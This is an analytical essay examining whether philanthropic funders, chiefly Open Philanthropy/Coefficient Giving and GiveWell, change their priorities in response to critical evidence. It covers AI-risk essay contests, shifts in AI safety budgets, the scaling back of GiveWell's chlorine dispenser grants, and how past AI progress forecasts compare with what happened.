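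Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates and was surprised that it won. Daniel Eth thought it obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders replied that when people with a lot of money at stake don't expect something, that is at least some evidence against it.

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part. The superforecasters were much less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff were, and Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament before this award, but in December 2022,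 two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

That grant is better evidence of sincerity than the prizes are, because a funder that wanted only to look open-minded could have stopped at $75,000. But the grant also turned an independent critic into a grantee, so the institute's next challenge to Open Philanthropy's views would come from people whose salaries Open Philanthropy helped to pay.

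The criticism seems to have had little effect on the judges. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft answered that staff opinions varied and that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any judge had changed an estimate or learned something else useful, but got no answer in the discussion.

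### Why the winners were all sceptics

Yudkowsky thinks the result was predictable. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he complains that Open Philanthropy gave all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, when he believes the truth lay in the other direction. He compares the winners to critics who tell a dictator that the country needs two Stalins. In his view, Open Philanthropy wanted to look daring while holding opinions that respectable people would tolerate, and sceptical essays helped it do both.

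In this claim, the confirmation pressure comes from academics, donors and friends who would have found a more extreme view embarrassing, and it pushes the estimate down.

All six winners were sceptical, which looks lopsided, but the best entries may not have been evenly divided between the two directions. The chance of six sceptical winners would have been 1 in 64 if they were, but about 1 in 4 if 80% of the best entries were sceptical. At least one respectable entry went the other way. Marius Hobbhahn argued for shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast and won nothing.

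Schukraft said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest looked for the best challenges to the organisation's views. That only partly explains the result, since someone who puts the risk at 90% also challenges a panel whose estimates run from 5% to 50%. A better explanation may be that the contest asked for novel considerations, and the judges had heard the alarming arguments many times, often from friends. They had heard plenty of sceptical arguments too, though perhaps not such careful ones.

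A predictable set of winners also doesn't show that the judges' estimates were biased. It would be a bad sign if changes in those estimates were predictable, but Yudkowsky says only that he could have predicted who would win, and the winning essays barely moved the estimates. A judge who expects brilliant sceptical essays and reads merely good ones should become slightly more worried about AI risk, even if those essays deserve prizes.

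Yudkowsky's appeal to later events also addresses only part of the result. Events since 2023 have favoured people who expected rapid progress, but five of the six winning essays were about the danger from AGI rather than when it would arrive. Sanders, who had expected three of each, noticed this with some annoyance. Whether AGI would cause a catastrophe is still unknown. The commenter titotal objects to Yudkowsky's wider complaint on the same grounds, since nobody can yet check a forecast of ruin against the outcome.

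One commenter in the discussion reverses Yudkowsky's story, suggesting that a dysfunctional funder might just as well want outside forecasters to be more alarmed than it is, because that would make its own views look moderate. If the theory can explain either result this easily, the actual result doesn't support it much. The commenter adds that Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have held the contest if the Future Fund hadn't started one and then collapsed, and that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't seem excited by the entries.

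Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports behind these estimates as earnest attempts to work out the truth and make the reasoning public. Yudkowsky agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest but said their conclusions were still self-serving. He argued that it is hard to keep what funders and friends like to hear from influencing one's beliefs about AI, and that the staff had not taken this difficulty seriously.

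This argument is stronger than the one about the prizes, and it applies to almost everyone in the field, including people whose friends admire them for expecting disaster. But it is a little unfair to the contest's organiser, Schukraft, who wrote during the contest that groupthink was an underappreciated worry in effective altruism, and described a separate project that would bring staff together with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

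The winners are evidence against the simplest kind of confirmation pressure, because a funder that wanted only to hear that its cause was important probably wouldn't have paid $300,000, including the tournament prize, to people who thought it less important. But that was less than a thousandth of what Open Philanthropy had granted to the field by then. The published results would also have looked much the same if the judges had been determined not to change their minds.

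### A contest that reported its effects

In September 2022, GiveWell announced a contest to find mistakes in its estimates of how much good particular health programmes do per dollar. It received 49 entries and gave two of them $20,000 each, eight others $5,000 each and the remaining 39 entries $500 each. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique that helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

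Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who wrote one of the two top entries, proposed several corrections to GiveWell's estimate for a programme that supplies chlorine dispensers for drinking water. GiveWell expected to accept some and reject others, and to change its estimate by very roughly 5% to 10%. It thought the contest as a whole might shift money between programmes, but was unlikely to add any programme to its list of recommended charities or remove one. A researcher picked out 100 suggestions from the entries and recorded which GiveWell planned to work on.

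The other top entry, by Noah Haber, described a mistake that could matter more for AI than for chlorine. A funder that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated, especially if some estimates are much less certain than others. This can happen even when every estimate is unbiased and nobody wants a particular answer. Suppose one well-studied programme does 10 units of good and ten speculative ones do 8 each. If the estimate for each speculative programme is equally likely to be 4 or 12, at least one will almost certainly look better than the well-studied programme, and the funder will choose it and get 8 units instead of 10.

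GiveWell agreed that this was a real problem it had never fully dealt with, but doubted that Haber's full statistical remedy was worth the complexity. The same error could inflate the case for AI safety even at a funder under no pressure to confirm the cause. Marking down its least certain estimates might help such a funder.

The Happier Lives Institute's critique had a larger effect than the chlorine entry. GiveWell had assumed that treating children for parasitic worms raises their later incomes by a constant amount throughout their working lives. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that the benefit should shrink over time. Over 40 years, a benefit that shrinks by 2% a year adds up to about 31% less than a constant one, before discounting. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, and calculated that the change would have influenced $2 million to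 $8 million in funding.

If the deworming money could instead have gone to something as good as deworming had seemed, the correction was worth roughly $0.2 million to $2.4 million, or 10 to 120 times the $20,000 prize. But the three researchers wrote the correction before anyone had offered a prize. They had their own reasons to disagree with GiveWell, and GiveWell rewarded them later.

Plant criticised the contest itself. In a comment on Arjmand (2022), *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, he wrote that GiveWell was asking people to check its working rather than to change its mind. The rules excluded proposals for different programmes and apparently also arguments about how to measure good, even though such arguments could overturn GiveWell's priorities. Plant's institute, which measures good by asking people how satisfied they are, had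 concluded that treating depression with therapy was about nine times as cost-effective as giving cash.

Arjmand replied for GiveWell that narrow critiques were easier to compare and more likely to affect the large funding decisions due at the end of that year. She welcomed broader criticism outside the contest. These reasons are sensible, but the narrow scope means that GiveWell's good record here comes from questions on which it was fairly comfortable to be wrong, since a charity evaluator can lower its estimate for chlorine dispensers without raising doubts about whether it should exist.

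### Choosing the judges

In the two AI contests, the funder asked a question that could have embarrassed it but did not report how the answers affected its funding. GiveWell did report this for its contest, but its question did not carry the same risk.

| | Who judged | What critics could challenge | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's reviews | No judge; authors published responses | One report at a time | Author's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing |
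| Future Fund, 2022 | Fund staff, with a superforecaster panel able to award extra prizes | Probability of catastrophe and date of AGI | None, because FTX collapsed |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | An anonymous panel of its own staff and contractors | Probability of catastrophe and date of AGI | A comment that views had not moved "a ton" |
| GiveWell, 2022 | Its own staff | Cost-effectiveness estimates for particular programmes | Expected changes to estimates, and dollars affected for deworming |

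David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised effective altruism's views on AI, asked Open Philanthropy to appoint outside judges for the contest. In a comment on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement, he wrote that an ordinary foundation would put at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading scientists and other experts. It would also allow at least six months and would not discourage long papers. Thorstad expected the contest mainly to confirm what Open Philanthropy already believed, because groups of like-minded people tend to reinforce one another's opinions.

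Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted essays that would change its own thinking, and an outsider could not easily represent its point of view. Another commenter, Larks, added that a prize for persuading an outside judge would be no use to Open Philanthropy if its staff found the argument unconvincing. Thorstad answered that Open Philanthropy should want good arguments, not just ones it happens to like.

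Both sides have a point. Only the funder's staff can report whether an argument changed their minds, but they are badly placed to judge whether it should have. An outside panel could give its own estimate before and after reading the entries. If the panel's estimate changed a lot and the staff's didn't, the staff would have to explain what they knew that the panel didn't. They might have a good explanation, since they have studied AI for longer. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have provided a similar comparison.

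David Mathers, another commenter, suggested that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgement of a more varied group. That would be a much stronger protection than a prize, but much harder for a principal donor to accept. A funder could start by tying only part of its budget to the group's estimate. If it gave $100 million a year to AI safety, for example, it could commit to splitting $10 million of that between AI and global health according to the estimate.

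Publishing the effect on spending is harder for an AI funder than for GiveWell, which has a spreadsheet linking each estimate to a ranking of programmes. But Open Philanthropy had already published the range of its judges' estimates when it announced the contest. It could have asked the judges the same two questions again in September and published their answers with the winners' names.

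## Cases in which funders changed their priorities

Taking up a cause or abandoning a programme is better evidence of what a funder believes than awarding prizes for criticism, which it can do without changing its plans. These decisions redirect large sums, and some grantees lose their income. Open Philanthropy took up AI risk after Karnofsky had publicly criticised the best-known group working on it. GiveWell stopped funding most of a water programme after independent surveys showed that far fewer people were using it than expected.

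### Karnofsky's path from critic to funder

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016, describes how he came to fund work on it. At first he found the subject fascinating and accepted that very powerful AI was possible, but he doubted that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) deserved donations.

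His main reason was that hardly anybody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. He also thought the institute's staff were unrealistic, because they seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

By 2012, when he published a long critique of the institute, Karnofsky thought the experts objected to its apparent assumption that advanced AI would be an "agent" that pursues its own goals. He thought people could instead build "tools", which give users information and leave any action to them. His friends in technical fields often found this idea intuitive.

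This explanation turned out to be wrong. If AI researchers had strong objections, somebody who got their attention should have been able to draw them out. But after moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI, and they gave him the impression that their colleagues ignored the subject, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss it.

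Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book with much the same message as the institute's. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. The published criticisms didn't persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

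Funding followed fairly quickly. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a grant competition at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. The change took about eight years from when he first heard the argument, and less than three from the critique.

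Open Philanthropy paid for a brief investigation of its own, which began in January 2014, but most of the evidence cost it nothing, because the book and the reaction to it would have existed anyway. The case is therefore a decent test of whether a funder will notice available evidence, but it shows little about whether one will pay for unwelcome evidence.

Karnofsky had to contradict a position he had defended at length in public, which people usually dislike doing. But he had no AI programme to close and no AI grantees to let down, so he was under much less pressure from prior commitments than an AI funder would be today. He acknowledges that his social circle had also changed. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, but he calls this a relatively minor factor.

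He also changed his standards for judging such arguments, which may matter more in the long run than his change of mind about AI. He became less inclined to count a lack of expert endorsement against an idea, and he took ideas more seriously if they were getting attention among effective altruists. He also needed less evidence to conclude that experts had failed to engage with an unusual idea.

He had good reasons for this, since no academic field covered the risks from advanced AI and the experts he had imagined didn't exist. But the new standards make it easier for the next argument from the same community to succeed, and harder for outsiders' indifference to count against that argument. He also concluded that people with impressive achievements in other fields were often too busy to think carefully about such topics. He may well be right, but a funder who holds this view can discount almost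 any eminent critic.

### The published estimates since 2016

Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that the 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was based partly on the rate of progress at the time. People at the organisation have since published or reported quite a few figures, which are not strictly comparable because they come from different people and answer somewhat different questions.

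| | When powerful AI might arrive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's view around 2020, as a commenter recalls it | Median about 30 years away | About 10% |
| Staff reports by Davidson and Carlsmith, 2021 | About 8% by 2036 | About 5% |
| Contest judges, 2023 | 10% to 45% by 2043 | 5% to 50%, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
| Head of AI safety and biosecurity grants, 2026 | Possibly within a few years | No figure |

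The top row comes from a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had some inside knowledge of the organisation. The 30-year figure is close to the median in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation in living brains.

Estimated timelines have changed a lot, but estimates of the probability of catastrophe show no clear trend. In the toy calculation at the beginning, that probability determined the budget. In its September 2026 announcement of its expansion, Coefficient Giving gave no such probability and relied on shorter timelines instead. This can be reasonable, because a funder that expects the danger sooner has less time to spend its money usefully. But it means that outsiders can't check whether the funder's estimate of the probability has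 risen or fallen as its budget has grown.

One of the revisions towards earlier dates came from within Open Philanthropy. Cotra's forecast left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson built a model that included this and gave considerably earlier dates. Open Philanthropy had therefore paid one employee to correct another's estimate, and the correction worked, although it made the cause look more urgent.

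Davidson's report appeared two months after the release of ChatGPT, when short timelines had become respectable. A commenter who did much of the engineering says that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features and dealing with feedback. This counts against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had been holding the report back. Another commenter points out that two months would be extremely fast for a dysfunctional organisation to notice a change in public mood, revise its strategy and polish a long technical report.

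This is a good answer to the charge of suppression, and it also shows that published estimates can lag well behind what the staff know. Another commenter remembers that about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it gave a confidential talk in 2018. They wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked for secrecy because they feared that openness would attract people to building AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. Outsiders who rely on published figures may therefore date a change of mind years too late.

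Davidson's 2021 report gave later dates for advanced AI than Cotra's, but overall the revisions have brought the expected date much closer. When revisions keep going in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably too small. This is some evidence against critics who think loyalty to the cause made Open Philanthropy too alarmed, at least about dates.

### What moved the AI budget in 2025 and 2026

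Despite Berger's caution in March, Coefficient Giving now expects to roughly triple its spending on AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. The head of the programme said their own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software largely by themselves, AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth, and daily use of the products. Anyone could see this evidence, and Coefficient Giving didn't have to commission any of it.

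Coefficient Giving's staff had also changed their minds about what money could do. According to its annual letter, the technical safety team concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, and that a shortage of money and people now limited the field more than a shortage of good research ideas did. The team called for proposals and made more than 200 grants that year. In the formula for dividing a budget, the team's conclusion raises *a*, the amount that AI work has to offer, which has the same effect as a higher estimate of the risk.

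But the total amount of money also changed. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that a "chaotic macro environment" had led the organisation to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders intended. By 2026, Good Ventures was eager to speed up its spending.

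AI safety, security and fieldbuilding made up about a third of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. If its staff had tripled their estimate of the risk and nothing else had changed, then under the formula that share would have risen to about 60%, and the AI budget would have grown by about 80%. Tripling the AI budget would also have required the total budget to grow by about two thirds. An increase this large therefore probably depends on a richer or more impatient donor, regardless of how the estimates have changed.

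Coefficient Giving's spending on other causes supports the same conclusion. Its biosecurity grants rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, reports that both organisations lowered their funding bars during the year, GiveWell from eight times its benchmark to six and Coefficient Giving from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000.

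Coefficient Giving also lost Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, who had produced its best-known estimates and all left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but thought it healthy that other organisations could now do such work. He named rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026. Meanwhile, grantmaking sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety institute. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026.

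If AI is a few years from transforming the world, this haste makes sense, and outside researchers can still correct the organisation's views. But Berger himself notes a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money. In-house researchers used to help close that gap. The arrangement gives staff less time to discover their mistakes in the year when those mistakes would do the most harm.

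Other AI safety funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which tries to keep a running list of them, gives these figures:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

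According to the bulletin, some money may appear in more than one row. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an exception to the general growth because its planned range for 2026 includes amounts above and below what it recommended in 2025. That range alone doesn't show that the fund changed its estimate of AI risk.

In none of these budget changes did a funder cut spending because it had concluded that AI was less dangerous than it had thought. The FTX Future Fund had promised to respond to lower estimates, but bankruptcy ended its grants before anyone could see whether it would. A smaller donor may have made such a cut without announcing it.

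The lack of an example of a large funder cutting its AI programme is only weak evidence of bias. Most news about AI capabilities since 2022 has been of faster progress, so even an unbiased funder might have had no reason to cut. But the record doesn't show that funders are unbiased either, because a funder incapable of cutting its programme would have acted the same way.

If a funder eventually cut its AI safety budget, that might not mean it had become less worried about the risk. The Next Web (2026) points out that much of the expected money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies' shares. If those shares fell sharply, the budget could shrink even if the staff were as worried as ever. To interpret the cut, one would need to know whether the funder had cut AI safety by more than its other causes, and whether its published risk estimates had fallen first.

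### Chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi

GiveWell's experience with chlorine dispensers shows how a funder can come to scale back its support when it looks for evidence against its own grants. In January 2022 it recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action, a charity that installs tanks of liquid chlorine next to village water sources. People add a dose to their bucket to kill germs that cause diarrhoea. GiveWell estimated that the grant would do about seven times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, its benchmark. It thought the wider field of water treatment could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars.

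For two years, the programme's reported results were good. Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, and stayed within budget. Its own monitoring found that 56% of households with access were chlorinating their water in 2023, close to the 55% that GiveWell had projected. These reports came from people who wanted the programme to work, but nothing in them was cause for concern.

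The first warning came in March 2024 from a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded. It found much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action's surveys had in some of the same villages. The two sets of data were hard to compare because they were collected at different times and with different methods. So in late 2024 Evidence Action sent two teams to the same 69 villages. Its own staff repeated their usual survey, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household. The comparison suggested that about 40% fewer Kenyans were using the dispensers than Evidence Action had believed.

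GiveWell's *Lookback*, a September 2025 review of the grant, lowered the estimate of the grant's value from seven times the benchmark to five. GiveWell used the 40% correction for Kenya but guessed that the error in Uganda and Malawi was only 25%, because it had no direct evidence of a problem there. It called that guess extremely rough and had already paid for independent surveys in both countries.

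Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that the surveys found about 70% fewer people with detectable chlorine in their water than the organization's monitoring had indicated. GiveWell had subtracted roughly 10% in its original analysis to allow for overestimation, so it had correctly predicted the direction of the error but greatly underestimated its size.

Evidence Action blames a monitoring system that wasn't independent of the programme. To save money, it relied on local volunteers to list households for its staff to test. The same volunteers looked after the dispensers and encouraged people to use them, so they were more likely to think of households that used them. Suppose 20 of a village's 100 households chlorinate their water, and the volunteer lists 36 households, including all 20. Even an honest tester would find chlorine in 56% of the listed households,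 although only 20% of the village's households use it.

The testing also left room for interpretation, because staff judged the amount of chlorine by comparing the colour of a sample with a colour wheel. GiveWell suspects that they may have read the results too favourably. As quality checks, Evidence Action had supervisors telephone 5% to 10% of the households to follow up, and analysts looked for suspicious locations and times. These checks could confirm that staff had followed the procedure, but not that the procedure was sound.

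Evidence Action is now closing its dispensers in Malawi and keeping 55% of those in Uganda. By its calculations, the remaining Ugandan operation saves a year of healthy life for $618, just under its limit of $690, while the Malawian one does so for $1,061. In 2022, GiveWell had estimated that Malawi was the most cost-effective of the three countries. That estimate turned out to contain a very large error, as one would expect from Haber's criticism of GiveWell's methods.

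GiveWell did not renew its support in Malawi and Uganda. It decided this about four years after the grant and two years after the first warning. The closures will take another 24 months, partly so that governments can take over some of the dispensers. Hundreds of thousands of people who use the dispensers will lose access. GiveWell still thinks the original grant was right given what it knew at the time, but says it should have paid for independent checks sooner. All its recent safe water grants include external surveys.

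This case supports the accuracy argument more than any other here. GiveWell paid for the evidence that undermined its own grant, published what it found and moved the money. GiveWell also funds other research of this kind. In 2025 it made 18 grants mainly to learn things that would improve later decisions. They were worth about $39 million, or about a ninth of the roughly $350 million it expected to give away that year.

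Part of the retreat was due mainly to a higher funding bar rather than to evidence about the programme. GiveWell decided in August 2024, before Evidence Action's follow-up survey, not to renew the Kenyan part, which it had estimated from the start was worth only four times the benchmark. Because its budget was tight, GiveWell could leave Kenya without saying that the programme had disappointed it, and it stressed that the higher bar was no criticism of Evidence Action. This explanation is kind to the grantee and probably fair here, but a funder could also use it to hide a mistake.

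GiveWell and Evidence Action have not given up on chlorinating water. GiveWell is considering a pilot of the dispensers in northern Nigeria, where there is more disease. Evidence Action is continuing with devices that chlorinate piped water automatically, even though preliminary results from Uganda and Malawi suggest that its monitoring overstated their use as well. It argues that this programme is young enough to fix. Staw's business students might have made the same argument about their failing divisions, but problems in young programmes often can be fixed.

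### Why retreat is harder in AI

GiveWell could compare a claim of five million dispenser users with a survey that found about two million. An AI safety funder can check little in this way. It can count researchers, papers and organisations, but these counts are more like the number of dispensers than the number of people who drink clean water, because they measure the work funded rather than its effect on AI risk.

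MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is one of the grantees Berger is proudest of. It began in 2019 as a side project with a $250,000 grant, and now takes about 100 participants at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An independent survey could verify that figure fairly cheaply, but the figure doesn't measure whether their research is useful.

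Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it aimed to help people alive today, as well as future generations, partly because it wanted some causes in which it and others could tell whether its grants were working. It thought this was far more likely in fields such as criminal justice, immigration, housing and science than in most of its other work.

Even in those fields, the evidence was open to dispute. Open Philanthropy was patient with its US policy grants despite the discouraging calculations, and Berger now lists the movement to build more housing, which Open Philanthropy was the first to fund on a large scale, among the organisation's biggest successes. Perhaps the staff were right to wait, but a funder with dozens of programmes can nearly always point to a success.

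Outsiders learn about most changes of mind only if the funder decides to publish them. Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's summary of his reversal, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), in a section of its website called "Notable Lessons". It had no obligation to do this and could have let a disappointing programme shrink without explaining why. Collections of published reversals therefore make funders look more willing to change course than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

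Karnofsky, Berger and Cari Tuna have each expressed regret about doing too little on a problem, and the remedy for that is to spend more on it. Karnofsky hoped to recognise the next cause like AI faster. Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had. Tuna, in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, wished that the organisation had moved more quickly on lead poisoning. GiveWell's admission about the dispensers is less comfortable, because correcting that mistake meant taking money away.

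Tuna's example also shows that demanding better evidence can do harm. The organisation identified lead as a possible cause in 2019 but moved slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data and research. Lead permanently damages children's brains, so later grants could not help the children who were exposed in the meantime. Good's theorem doesn't cover evidence that takes years to arrive, because it assumes that evidence can be gathered without expense or delay.

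## Forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts of AI progress that can already be checked give an indirect test of confirmation pressure. Open Philanthropy's case for spending on AI safety was stronger if powerful AI was coming soon. If a wish to confirm that case biased the staff, they should have predicted faster progress than occurred. In their best-known forecast, they instead predicted much slower progress than occurred.

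### What Cotra's report got wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, so she averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, or all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, based on trends in the price of computation, spending on a single training run, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less computation.

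Cotra was open about the uncertainty, giving a median of 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, by 20% to 30% a year. Growth hasn't reached that rate but still could in 2050, so her headline forecast can't be judged yet. But there are now six years of data on her three trends.

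Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Together, Cotra's trends implied that the effective computation available for training AI would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020, the industry would get there in about 22 years at Cotra's rate and about 12 at the actual rate. A more careful correction, which uses measured growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, moves that version's median from 2043 to 2030.

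Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. She had said she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. In her main source, the computation needed for one image recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three and a half years, or 22% to 41% a year, because she thought progress would be harder on a broad goal than on a narrow test. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment.

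Cotra could have kept the 68%, which would have made AI look more urgent, but she used her discretion to make it look further away. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is more direct than the error in the final date because it shows which way she leaned when the data didn't settle the choice.

She may have overestimated spending, however. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, then lowered her odds of this in 2022. The figure was also too high according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, whose author worked with the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasting site Metaculus settled the first year of a similar question, *Most expensive AI training run by year*, at $178 million. Alexander nevertheless thinks she was close on how fast spending would grow.

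### Forecasters without the same stake

To tell whether Cotra's forecasts were inflated, we need to know what people less attached to the cause expected. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked many such people. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They first forecast alone, then argued in writing in teams, and the organisers paid them for both accuracy and persuading others.

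Few people changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert finally estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster estimated 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, which the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The experts had closer ties to the funders' community, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished may also have been unusual, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

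By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
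| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said the superforecasters had given the gold medal a 1% chance. A commenter objected that it must have been at least 5%, because the tournament report gives 2025 as the date by which they saw a 5% chance. The institute's figure of 2.3% comes from its review after the event and is probably the best of the three. All three reflect poorly on the superforecasters. Yudkowsky himself had put the chance at 16%, so even someone who expected disaster thought a gold medal unlikely.

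The superforecasters did even worse on training costs. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. Metaculus's figure of $178 million is already well above what they expected for 2030. They made their forecasts two years after Cotra, and for a closer date.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model in place of her own, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Most superforecasters would have rejected the model anyway. When the organisers asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, under a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

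So Open Philanthropy's forecaster expected faster progress than these outsiders did, and AI then progressed faster than either had expected.

### Forecasts that Open Philanthropy bought

Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a $147,180 contract in March 2021 with Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate forecasts. A funder that wanted reassurance might instead have paid for forecasts that flattered its views. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three friends whose advice Karnofsky relied on in 2016, ran a contest on Hypermind in August 2021. He has said that Open Philanthropy funded it, presumably under this contract.

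*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. In August 2021 the best AI system scored 6.9% on the MATH test. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. When they made the forecasts, Steinhardt was surprised that they expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. AI passed 50% three years early. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021).

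The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single question therefore shows very little about bias. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, even with four more years.

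People learned from the surprise. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, and a year later the results fell well within his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters. Hypermind's forecasters, funded by Open Philanthropy, came last, and their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

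Open Philanthropy also tested forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus for bias. If a forecaster is unbiased, the truth should fall above their median about half the time, in the top tenth of their predicted range a tenth of the time, and so on. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test to 69 questions and found no bias overall. The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers.

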